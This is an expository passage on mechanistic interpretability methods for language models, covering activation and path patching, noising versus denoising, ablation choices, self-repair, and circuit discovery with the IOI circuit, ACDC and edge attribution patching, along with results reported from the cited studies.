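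The heads that activation patching finds can depend on which token the researcher corrupts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", they found at most one of the three name mover heads. When they changed the other two names instead, they found all three with almost every combination of method and metric.

The position of the patch matters as much. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) swapped activations between the first lines of couplets, pairing lines that ended in words with similar meanings but different rhymes, such as "grief" and "pain". In Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more, patching the last word of the line had a clear effect, peaking at 0.48 in the 4-billion model and 0.74 in the 32-billion one. Patching the line break that follows the word had no detectable effect at any model size. The experiment used only five pairs, and the 95% interval for the 4-billion model runs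 from 0.25 to 0.72, so the trend with size is more convincing than any single figure.

Patching more positions does not necessarily make the effect stronger or clearer. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), a study of models that take audio input, patched the answer position in a late layer and found that reversing the swap reversed the shift in the output, as expected. Patching every position in the same layer sometimes moved the output the wrong way. As a control, the study also patched the answer position in layer 1 and found almost no effect, which is an easy way to show that swapping activations doesn't move the output by itself.

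Finally, the researcher has to choose how much to replace at once, from several layers down to a single neuron or direction. In the factual recall task, patching several adjacent MLP blocks together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. With noise corruption, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times that sum for windows of three, five and ten layers, while the strongest single layer had only a weak effect. The layers may do something jointly that none of them does alone, so such a peak should be attributed to the whole window rather than the layer at its centre. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream and moving to smaller sites, using gradient-based approximations to speed up the sweep in large models.

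### Patching a single path

Replacing a head's output changes the input to every later component. Path patching replaces the head's term in the input to one chosen component only. Hanna and colleagues used it to trace the greater-than circuit.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a case where ordinary patching isn't enough. Component A affects the output, and so does a later component B that reads from A. A may work only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B strengthens or weakens its signal. Patching A or B as a whole gives the same result in both cases, but patching the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second. For an operator claim, this could distinguish a head that supplies an operand to an adding component from one that contributes to the answer on its own.

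Another way to narrow a patch is to replace only a head's query, key or value. *A Implies B* (2024) does this with logic puzzles such as "A or B implies C. D implies E", followed by the truth values of A, B and D and a question about C. The corrupted prompt asks about E instead, so answering it takes a different rule and a different fact. In Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, patching the query of head 11 in layer 19 had a large effect, so where this head attends depends on the question. On average, it put more than 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the rule in question. For head 6 in layer 23, only patching the value mattered. This head attends to much the same place whatever the question and passes on the information there.

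The study also reports that the larger Gemma-2-27B has heads that deal with the logical operator itself, and that these seem to be absent or weak in the 9B model. But it tested the 9B model only on puzzles with "or", while it tested the 27B model on both "or" and "and". Prompts that never change the operator are unlikely to reveal a head that responds to it, so some of the difference could come from the prompts.

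### Noising, denoising and three kinds of gate

Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the clean answer. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and checks whether the model still gives the clean answer. The two methods can pick out different components.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of two random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary. Denoising them one at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring one word doesn't recover the answer while the other is still random. The neuron's clean activation already reflects both words,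 so restoring it recovers the answer but doesn't show which components the neuron depends on.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases as gates, in which a receiving component combines inputs from two or more senders. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The table gives the receiver's output in the paper's toy model, where the two inputs to the ADDER contribute 1 and 1.5.

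| Clean inputs | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts from the top row and corrupts one input. The AND output falls to 0 and the ADDER output shrinks, but the OR output stays at 1, so both of the OR gate's inputs look irrelevant. Denoising starts from the bottom row and restores one input. The OR output rises to 1 and the ADDER output grows, but the AND output stays at 0. Patching one input at a time therefore misses OR gates when noising and AND gates when denoising. Testing inputs in combination would reveal these interactions, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable.

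The gates describe how components combine, not the logical words in the prompt. Chen and colleagues find OR gates in GPT-2 small's circuit for the John and Mary task, although the sentence doesn't contain the word "or". A model could also answer a question about "A or B" using an AND gate, in which all the components have to be present.

Most circuit searches use only noising. Chen and colleagues ran both noising and denoising and compared the connections each found. They classed a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, an OR gate if only denoising did, and an ADDER gate if both did. To check these labels, they removed one or two connections into the same receiver in GPT-2 small, and the results matched the definitions. For AND gates, removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing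 two did much more damage than removing one.

Chen and colleagues then used the combined method in three automated searches on three tasks, one of them greater-than, and compared circuits with the same number of connections, from 100 to 5,000. Removing the combined circuits from the model hurt performance more than removing the noising-only ones, which suggests that the combined circuits had missed fewer backup routes. They also varied less across random seeds. When run on their own, however, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as the noising-only ones, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes any practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

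The gate labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If noising keeps many more connections than denoising, some ADDER connections will show up only under noising and look like AND. Chen and colleagues handle this by giving both circuits the same number of connections, which seems reasonable but is still an assumption. The mix of gates also differed between search methods on the same task. One found roughly equal numbers of all three, while another found far more ADDER connections. Counts of AND or OR gates therefore depend as much on the search method as on the model. In the John and Mary circuit, AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions and OR gates joined heads with the same function, as one would expect if heads with the same function were backups for each other.

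### Facts, rules and premises in a written deduction

In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) used several contrasts at once to analyze a longer piece of reasoning. They gave four open models puzzles containing 8 to 18 facts and rules about letters, such as "Q is true" and "If Q then P". Following worked examples in the prompt, the model writes out a trace in which each step names one or more known facts as premises, then a rule, then the new fact that follows. Most of the tokens that the models gave a probability below 0.8 belonged to three decisions: which premise to use, whether to stop adding premises, and which rule to apply.

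The researchers built four kinds of prompt pair around these decisions.

| Change to the prompt | Decision measured | Heads the pair should find |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that the trace uses | Which premise to use | Reading facts, selecting a premise |
| Two rules, so that a step needs two premises instead of one | Whether to stop adding premises | Reading and matching rule conditions |
| The condition of a rule that the trace uses | Which rule to apply | Reading rules, selecting a rule |
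| The search strategy in the worked examples | Which premise to use | Reading and carrying out the strategy |

For each pair, they denoised the attention heads at two places. A head counted as a reading head if patching it at the altered text restored the clean decision, and as a deciding head if patching it at the token just before the decision did so. They scored heads by the average rise in the probability of the clean run's token, without the normalisation that Zhang and Nanda use.

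In all four models, the reading heads were mostly in earlier layers than the deciding heads. Among the deciding heads, those that match rule conditions were in the earliest layers, followed by those for the search strategy, those that select premises and rules, and those that decide when to stop. Rule selection depended on very few heads. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, restoring a single head raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points, and in the Qwen models the best head raised it by more than 12.

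Nguyen and colleagues then used a form of path patching to see which heads pass information to which. They corrupted one head in a clean run, saved the resulting activation in a later head, and put only that activation into a fresh clean run. In Llama, two heads in layers 11 and 12 that read rule conditions strongly affected a matching head in layer 19. A strong effect shows that one head influences another, but the influence may pass through other components, since those in between were free to change during the first run.

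The evidence for where these heads are is stronger than the evidence for what they do. Three of Llama's heads ranked among the best for reading facts, reading rules and reading rule conditions, so they may do something more general, such as passing on whatever text the next step needs. The contrasts also overlap. In the paper's example of a rule pair, changing the condition of Rule 2 makes the trace use M with Rule 5 instead of O with Rule 2. The premise therefore also changes, just before the model names the rule, so a head that only registers the premise could score well as a rule selector. The strategy pair comes closest to isolating an operator, because the final puzzle stays the same and only the procedure for solving it changes, from breadth-first search to another order.

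Nguyen and colleagues also zeroed the outputs of the best heads for the three decisions, which make up about 3% of all heads. The share of correct steps on their puzzles fell almost to zero in every model, a far larger drop than when they removed 3% of heads at random. Phi-4's accuracy on ProntoQA, an existing set of true-or-false logic problems, fell to 44.6%, which is no better than guessing. They tested only attention heads, so the MLP blocks may contribute as well. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, removing the heads for one decision did about as much harm as random removal, but removing the heads for all three did considerably more. Either answering general-knowledge questions involves the same deductive steps, or these heads have functions beyond the three decisions.

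## Ablation and models that compensate for it

Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much the behaviour degrades. Nguyen and colleagues used a form of it when they set the outputs of selected heads to zero. Ablation doesn't require matched prompt pairs, so a researcher can apply it to a whole benchmark. But the result depends on what replaces the component's output, and later parts of the model sometimes compensate for the loss.

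### Four ways to remove a head

A head adds a vector to the residual stream at each token. Part of that vector may be nearly the same for every prompt, while the rest depends on the text. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces the vector with its average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output from another prompt, which is the same as noising if the researcher chooses that prompt as a counterpart. A fourth method lets the head attend only to the first token. In many models, every text starts with the same marker token, which later tokens cannot influence, so the head adds the same vector for every prompt.

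| Method | What the head still contributes | How unusual this is for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Often very unusual, because the stream shrinks |
| Mean | Whatever the averaged prompts have in common | An average that perhaps no prompt produces |
| Resample | A full output with another prompt's content | A real output, but it may conflict with the rest of the stream |
| First token only | One fixed vector | Familiar for heads that often rest their attention there, less so for others |

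In mean ablation, the choice of prompts determines what information is removed. Averaging over addition problems with different numbers removes information about the operands but keeps anything the head contributes to signalling "add". To remove that as well, the researcher has to average over problems with several different operations.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that zeroing one head in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 68.3% to 0. The paper also gives evidence that the head attends overwhelmingly to the first token, so its output is probably close to constant and restricting its attention to that token should change little. Later layers may simply depend on that constant output, so the drop in score is not enough to show that the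 head is specialised for coding. The choice between zero and mean ablation mattered less for five heads important for maths. Removing them lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation.

Ablation also disturbs LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the stream, the final LayerNorm amplifies everything that remains, including other components' support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the resulting change in the right token's logit for a head with nothing but LayerNorm after it:

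change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after ablation, and the direct effect is what the head itself adds to the logit. If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it and S/S′ is 1.02, then the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The head therefore appears to contribute less than half of what it did, even though no other component has responded.

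Rushing and Nanda measured how ablating one head in Pythia-160M changed the LayerNorm scaling factor on the tokens where the head helped most. The factor shrank on 100% of those tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation. For another head in the last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had supported that token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the LayerNorm scaling factor at its original value.

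### Is the damage specific?

Ablation needs the same kind of control as amnesic probing, which here means removing an equal number of random heads. When Bair and colleagues removed five random heads, the GSM8K score fell by an average of 6.0 points, compared with 40.6 for the maths heads. The standard deviation was 5.8, so a single random set would be a poor control. It also makes sense to draw the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones, because they found "universal heads" in the first two layers, and removing these heads damages many tasks.

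Universal heads also show why the measure of specificity matters. When Bair and colleagues removed their maths heads, the GSM8K score fell by 40.6 points and scores on four general benchmarks fell by an average of 1.0, a difference of 39.6. Removing one universal head in the second layer lowered the GSM8K score by 77.3 points and the general average by 37.9, a difference of 39.4. Judged by this difference, the two results look equally specific, although removing the universal head also reduced scores on both coding benchmarks to zero.

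Selective damage, the loss on the target task minus the largest loss on any other task, is a stricter measure. The universal head's largest loss outside maths was 68.3 points on HumanEval, so its selective damage is only 9.0. For the maths heads it is 39.1, because their largest loss on the four general benchmarks was 1.5. Bair and colleagues don't report how removing the maths heads affected coding, so the 39.1 could fall if coding were included. The best comparisons for an operator claim are closely related tasks. If removing a supposed "add" head harms subtraction on the same numbers just as much, the head may only be supplying the operands.

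*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) singles out "reasoning heads", which became active after a model was trained to reason at length, but its ablation results give little reason to do so. Zeroing five to ten such heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered the score on AIME 2024, a 30-question maths competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. Removing heads associated with the base model did more damage on two of the four benchmarks, and removing heads associated with trivia questions reduced all four scores to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter version, removing the reasoning heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

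### Screening many heads at once

Testing heads one at a time is slow in a large model. Bair and colleagues instead remove random groups and estimate each head's effect from the combined results:

1. Draw a set of random masks, each of which removes 1% to 5% of the heads, and balance them so that every head is missing about equally often.
2. Run the model on about 100 questions under each mask and record its accuracy.
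3. Fit a linear model that predicts accuracy from which heads are missing.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, remove them together and check the damage on the full dataset.

The third step uses Lasso regression, which chooses the coefficients x to minimise

(1/2M) ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ Σ|xⱼ|

Here M is the number of masks, y holds the accuracies, Φ records which heads each mask removes, and β₀ is the baseline. The last term penalises non-zero coefficients, which drives most of them to zero. This suits a task that depends on only a few heads. Theory suggests that far fewer masks than heads can then be enough to identify them.

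On GSM8K, removing the five heads found by one search with 100 masks lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 48.4 points. A single pass that removed each of the 1,024 heads in turn found five whose removal lowered the score by 47.9 points. Repeating this pass after choosing each head increased the drop to 55.4 points but took 5,120 evaluations. The mask search saves fewer evaluations than these results suggest, because Bair and colleagues also tune the number of masks and the share of heads removed. Trying all nine of their recommended starting combinations would take 1,800 evaluations, more than the single pass.

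The search is also better at finding a damaging set than at picking out the same heads every time. With 100 masks, a third of its top five heads matched the top five from the single pass, and with 300 masks just over half did. Bair and colleagues attribute this to only two heads mattering much, which makes the others largely interchangeable. But with 100 masks, even the top two matched only half the time.

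The linear model approximates the damage from removing several heads as the sum of the damage from removing each one, and treats any interaction as noise. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which applies the method to 1,152 heads, calls this a ranking heuristic, not an assumption that the heads act independently. The heuristic can still hide redundancy. With 100 masks that each remove 2% of the heads, any given pair is removed together in only 0.04 masks on average, so the search rarely tests whether one head can replace the other.

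### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and self-repair

Researchers first noticed this kind of replacement in GPT-2 small's circuit for the John and Mary task. In 2022, Wang and colleagues removed the three name mover heads and found that other heads then contributed more to the right answer. They called eight of these heads "backup name movers". They suspected that dropout was responsible, since training with random parts disabled might lead a model to compensate for missing parts.

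In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each layer, they used the logit lens to measure its direct effect on the most likely token, then replaced the layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts to measure the total effect of losing it. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation also deprives later layers of information.

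To find out why, they measured every layer's direct effect again after the ablation. When they removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributed 1.0 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the removed effect explained 92% of the variation in the response, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of a few prompts.

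Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda removed single heads. They used ordinary text, including a million tokens of training data for Pythia-1B. They defined self-repair as the change in the right token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in later layers across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

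LayerNorm offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication. Another cause of this compensation is what they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron offset at least 10% of one head's effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. The neurons responsible varied between prompts, so it is hard to make a fixed list of backups.

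These mechanisms suggest that some self-repair is a side effect of the intervention rather than the work of a dedicated backup component. Rushing and Nanda also consider a more general explanation, in which many components successively improve the model's guess, so a later one can make an improvement that an earlier one didn't. They offer this as speculation and note that some heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have replacements. Because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, Rushing and Nanda expect partial repair to hide borderline components more often than the most important ones.

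### When single scores mislead

Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 3 and either of two heads, A and B, can supply all of it. Removing A costs 0, removing B costs 0, and removing both costs 3. The interaction between them is

loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B = 3 − 0 − 0 = 3

Ranking heads by single ablations would put these two at the bottom, alongside heads that do nothing. This is the OR gate described earlier, and denoising either head would raise the logit difference by 3. If the model instead needed both heads, removing one or both would lower the logit difference by 3. The interaction would then be −3, and adding the two single losses would overstate the heads' joint contribution.

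Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how such dependence enters ordinary patching scores. They prove that for any component

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction with the rest of the model

For head A this gives 0 = 3 + (−3). Redundancy has a negative sign here but a positive one in the pairwise calculation above, because the two formulas compare different things.

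The decomposition was tested on GPT-2 small with 1,000 John and Mary prompts, using unrelated names in the corrupted versions. The table gives the effects for five of the heads, measured in logit difference.

| Head | Function in the circuit | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the answer to the output | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | 0.113 | −0.368 |
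| Layer 8, head 6 | Steers the name movers | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Lowers the right answer's score | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 |

The name mover in the top row ranked first of 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. Nine other heads detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. All nine ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising. These heads have little effect on a corrupted prompt because it contains no repeated name to detect.

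The two rankings agree more when the prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, their correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task where the prompts differ by one word, 0.919 on the John and Mary task with the names swapped, and 0.509 with unrelated names. For greater-than it was 0.513, and in the larger GPT-2 XL it fell to 0.10. This fits a bound that Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δM‖ × ‖δB‖ × C

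Here δM is how much the component's output differs between the prompts, δB is how much the rest of the stream differs, and C is the maximum curvature of the later computation. If that computation simply adds the two changes, the interaction is zero. But choosing prompts that keep the interaction small can also hide part of the mechanism. With swapped names, all four induction heads, which help detect the repeated name, fell out of the top 26 under noising.

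Groups of heads can interact so strongly that removing more heads does less damage. Ablating the 26 heads in the published John and Mary circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was ablated.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues found partial redundancy between two early MLP blocks in the greater-than task. They measured the mean logit of the later years minus that of the others. Removing block 1 lowered this difference by 0.374, removing block 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction, which is the amount by which the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops, is 0.216. Because these figures are logit differences, they aren't comparable with the probability differences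 Hanna and colleagues reported.

They also retested the backup name movers. Wang and colleagues had described four of the eight as similar to name movers, but three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The effect of another backup head rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were missing, and yet another switched from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Wang and colleagues had measured direct effects after mean ablation, so the new results don't necessarily contradict theirs, but they suggest that "backup" is too broad a name for all eight heads.

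Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend using the gap between noising and denoising as a warning. A large gap means that a component's importance depends on the state of the rest of the model, so a ranking of single components may miss part of the mechanism. The gap doesn't show which other components are involved. The three unresponsive backup heads had negative interactions with the model as a whole but almost none with the name movers. Finding the interacting components requires removing pairs or groups, and Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 possible pairs of heads. Grouping heads by suspected function can narrow the search, but only an exhaustive search is guaranteed to find every interaction.

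### What damage can and cannot establish

Large, selective damage from removing a component shows that the behaviour depends on it under the tested conditions, but not what the component computes. Most of the GSM8K damage in Llama-3.1-8B came from two heads. As Bair and colleagues point out, Nikankin and colleagues found in 2024 that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Removing them would ruin addition even if they only passed the numbers to other components that add. In smaller Llama models, removing a single head reduced scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests to chance and left scores on three other benchmarks intact. Bair and colleagues suspect that this head handles the question format rather than storing knowledge.

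A model may use a component even if ablating it does no damage. Another head may have taken over its role, LayerNorm may have amplified the remaining signal, or a neuron that opposed the component may have stopped firing. To check for such compensation, a researcher can measure the component's direct effect, restore its clean activation in a corrupted run, hold later components and the LayerNorm scale fixed during the ablation, or ablate the component together with likely substitutes. If none of these tests shows an effect, the model probably doesn't need the component on prompts like those tested, though it may still use the component on other prompts.

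## Searching for a whole circuit and scoring it

Patching and ablation test one component or one small group at a time. A circuit search combines many such tests to find a set of components and connections that can together produce the behaviour. Researchers first searched by hand, and they still test automated searches against the circuit found that way for the John and Mary task.

### The John and Mary circuit

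Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They filled 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They proposed a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

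The researchers searched backwards from the output using path patching. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution in a sentence with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then took the heads with the largest effects and looked for earlier heads that influenced the queries, keys or values of those heads. At each stage they also checked where the new heads attend and tested what they seemed to do. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The "S" in one of the class names stands for the subject, John.

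| Class | Heads | Where the heads attend | Main evidence for the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | From the last token to "Mary" | Their weights copy names in general |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the last token to the names | Their weights lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | From the last token to the second "John" | Without their signal, name movers attend more to the first "John" |
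| Duplicate token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Two of them attend to earlier copies of a token in random text |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to the token after the first | Two of them continue repeated random sequences |
| Previous token | 2 | From the token after the first "John" back to it | They attend to the previous token in random text |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | They affect the answer when the name movers are missing |

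The name-mover label is the best supported. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block and multiplied it by the head's value and output matrices, then by the unembedding matrix. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This calculation shows what the head would write if it attended fully to a name, so it tests copying separately from where the head attends.

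For the S-inhibition heads, they asked what the signal contains. It could identify the name to avoid ("John") or the position to avoid (where the first "John" stands). They patched in the heads' outputs from sentences that changed one of these and kept the other, and found that a simple sum fits the results well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

In the formula, position is 1 if the signal points to the original place and −1 if it points to Mary's. Name is 1 for the original name, −1 for the other name and 0 for an unrelated one. When both are reversed, the formula predicts −3.30, and the measured value was −3.16. These heads therefore pass on mostly position information, which isn't clear from the label "inhibition".

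The evidence for the earlier heads is thinner. Wang and colleagues didn't check whether the duplicate token heads' weights detect matching tokens or copy positions, citing lack of time. The induction heads are named for a behaviour known from other work, predicting that whatever followed a token last time will follow it again. They do this on random text, but in this circuit they seem to supply the position of the first "John" instead, and Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how.

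The circuit also contains no MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues left them all running throughout, after finding that the model could still do the task when they removed any one block other than the first. It could not do the task when they removed every block after the first, so the MLP blocks contribute something the circuit doesn't explain.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside it and measured the average logit difference, F(C). F(M) is the same quantity for the full model. Faithfulness compares the two:

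|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

The circuit therefore kept a logit difference of about 3.10 out of 3.56, or 87%.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits and either is enough to give the right answer. A researcher who finds only one of them will get a perfect faithfulness score. Completeness deals with this by requiring the circuit and the model to respond alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit,

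|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If K is the whole of the circuit that the researcher found, the left term drops to nothing while the model carries on with the second circuit, so the gap is large.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found small gaps. They then searched for large gaps by adding heads to K one at a time, each time choosing the head that widened the gap most. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete by the paper's own definition. The subsets found this way mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

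Minimality asks whether every head in the circuit is needed. A head v passes if there is some set K of other heads for which

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value in some such test. This is a much easier requirement than completeness, because the researcher needs to find only one suitable K for each head, while completeness has to hold for all of them. A threshold of 1% also lets in heads that contribute very little.

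Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive version that left out the negative and backup heads and the less clear-cut duplicate token and induction heads. The naive circuit had 13 heads, half as many as the full one, but its faithfulness gap was only 0.1. By faithfulness alone, it would be the better circuit. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it was missing parts, although the targeted search found similarly bad subsets for both circuits.

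Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict where the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding a repeated name, then repeating Mary's name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the average logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model gave "John" the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra sentence about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This result supports the proposed algorithm in a way that none of the three scores does, but they acknowledge that the evidence is limited. Someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, and the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in them, which the original analysis doesn't cover.

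### Removing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The researcher still chooses the behaviour, the prompt pairs, the metric and the level of detail. ACDC then treats the model as a graph whose edges are the connections from each component's output to the input of each later one:

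1. Start with the whole graph and go through the components from the output back to the input.
2. For each edge into the current component, replace the activation it carries with the one from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the reduced graph.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

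Suppose τ is 0.01 and the divergence is currently 0.050. The search removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.054, but keeps it if the divergence would rise to 0.075. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the model less closely.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge for each value of τ that the researcher tries. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so the compute required soon becomes large.

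ACDC tends to miss components that lower the right answer's score. It didn't recover the negative name movers when the metric was logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues also report that the results are very sensitive to the metric and the corrupted prompts, and in one case to the order in which the algorithm tests the edges. Order matters most where two connections can replace each other, as in an OR gate. ACDC removes the first one it tests, because the second is enough to preserve the output, and then keeps the second. The resulting circuit is faithful but lacks one of the two connections.

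### Estimating every connection at once

Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each edge by estimating the effect of a patch from a gradient. Let z be an activation on the clean prompt, z′ the same activation on the corrupted prompt and L the metric. Then

change in L ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂L/∂z

The gradient ∂L/∂z gives the rate at which L changes as each number in z changes. The dot product multiplies each rate by the proposed change in that number and adds the results. For example, if the gradient is (2, 1) and the patch changes z by (0.5, −0.2), the estimated change in L is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8.

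In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied attribution patching to edges, a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). A component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so the gradient with respect to that input is the same for every edge leading into it. Scoring all 32,000 edges therefore takes one run on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass to compute gradients. The researcher sorts the edges by the absolute value of their scores and keeps the top k.

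Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks by checking how well each recovered the edges of the handmade circuits. EAP did better on two and ACDC on the third. But EAP's scores estimated real patching effects poorly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variation in those effects and were about twice as large on average. A method can evidently rank edges much as a human researcher did without measuring their effects accurately. Syed and colleagues also point out that the handmade circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a doubtful standard. They recommend running EAP first and then using ACDC on what remains.

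The estimate fails when the gradient at the clean activation poorly predicts the effect of a larger change. For example, if a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, changing its query slightly has almost no effect, but replacing the query completely could move its attention to another token. KL divergence is an extreme case that EAP can't use at all, because it is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every edge.

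Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), scores the edge from component u to component v as

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂zᵥ, summed over m blends of the two prompts' embeddings

where zᵥ is the input to v. Suppose u's output is a single number that changes by 1, and the gradients at five blends are 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, with the last one at the clean prompt. EAP uses only the last and gives a score of 0, while EAP-IG averages them and gives 1. Five blends were enough in practice, so the method takes about five times as many gradient computations as EAP and still far fewer runs than ACDC.

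They tested both methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small and scored the circuits by normalised faithfulness, which is calculated like the patching score but with the circuit's result in place of the patched run's. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs like the full model. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on all six tasks. The gap was about 0.1 on greater-than for small circuits and at least 0.2 when the model had to name a capital's country. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block too low. As a result, many of the heads it selected had no input, and nothing remained of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges once the researchers removed the disconnected parts.

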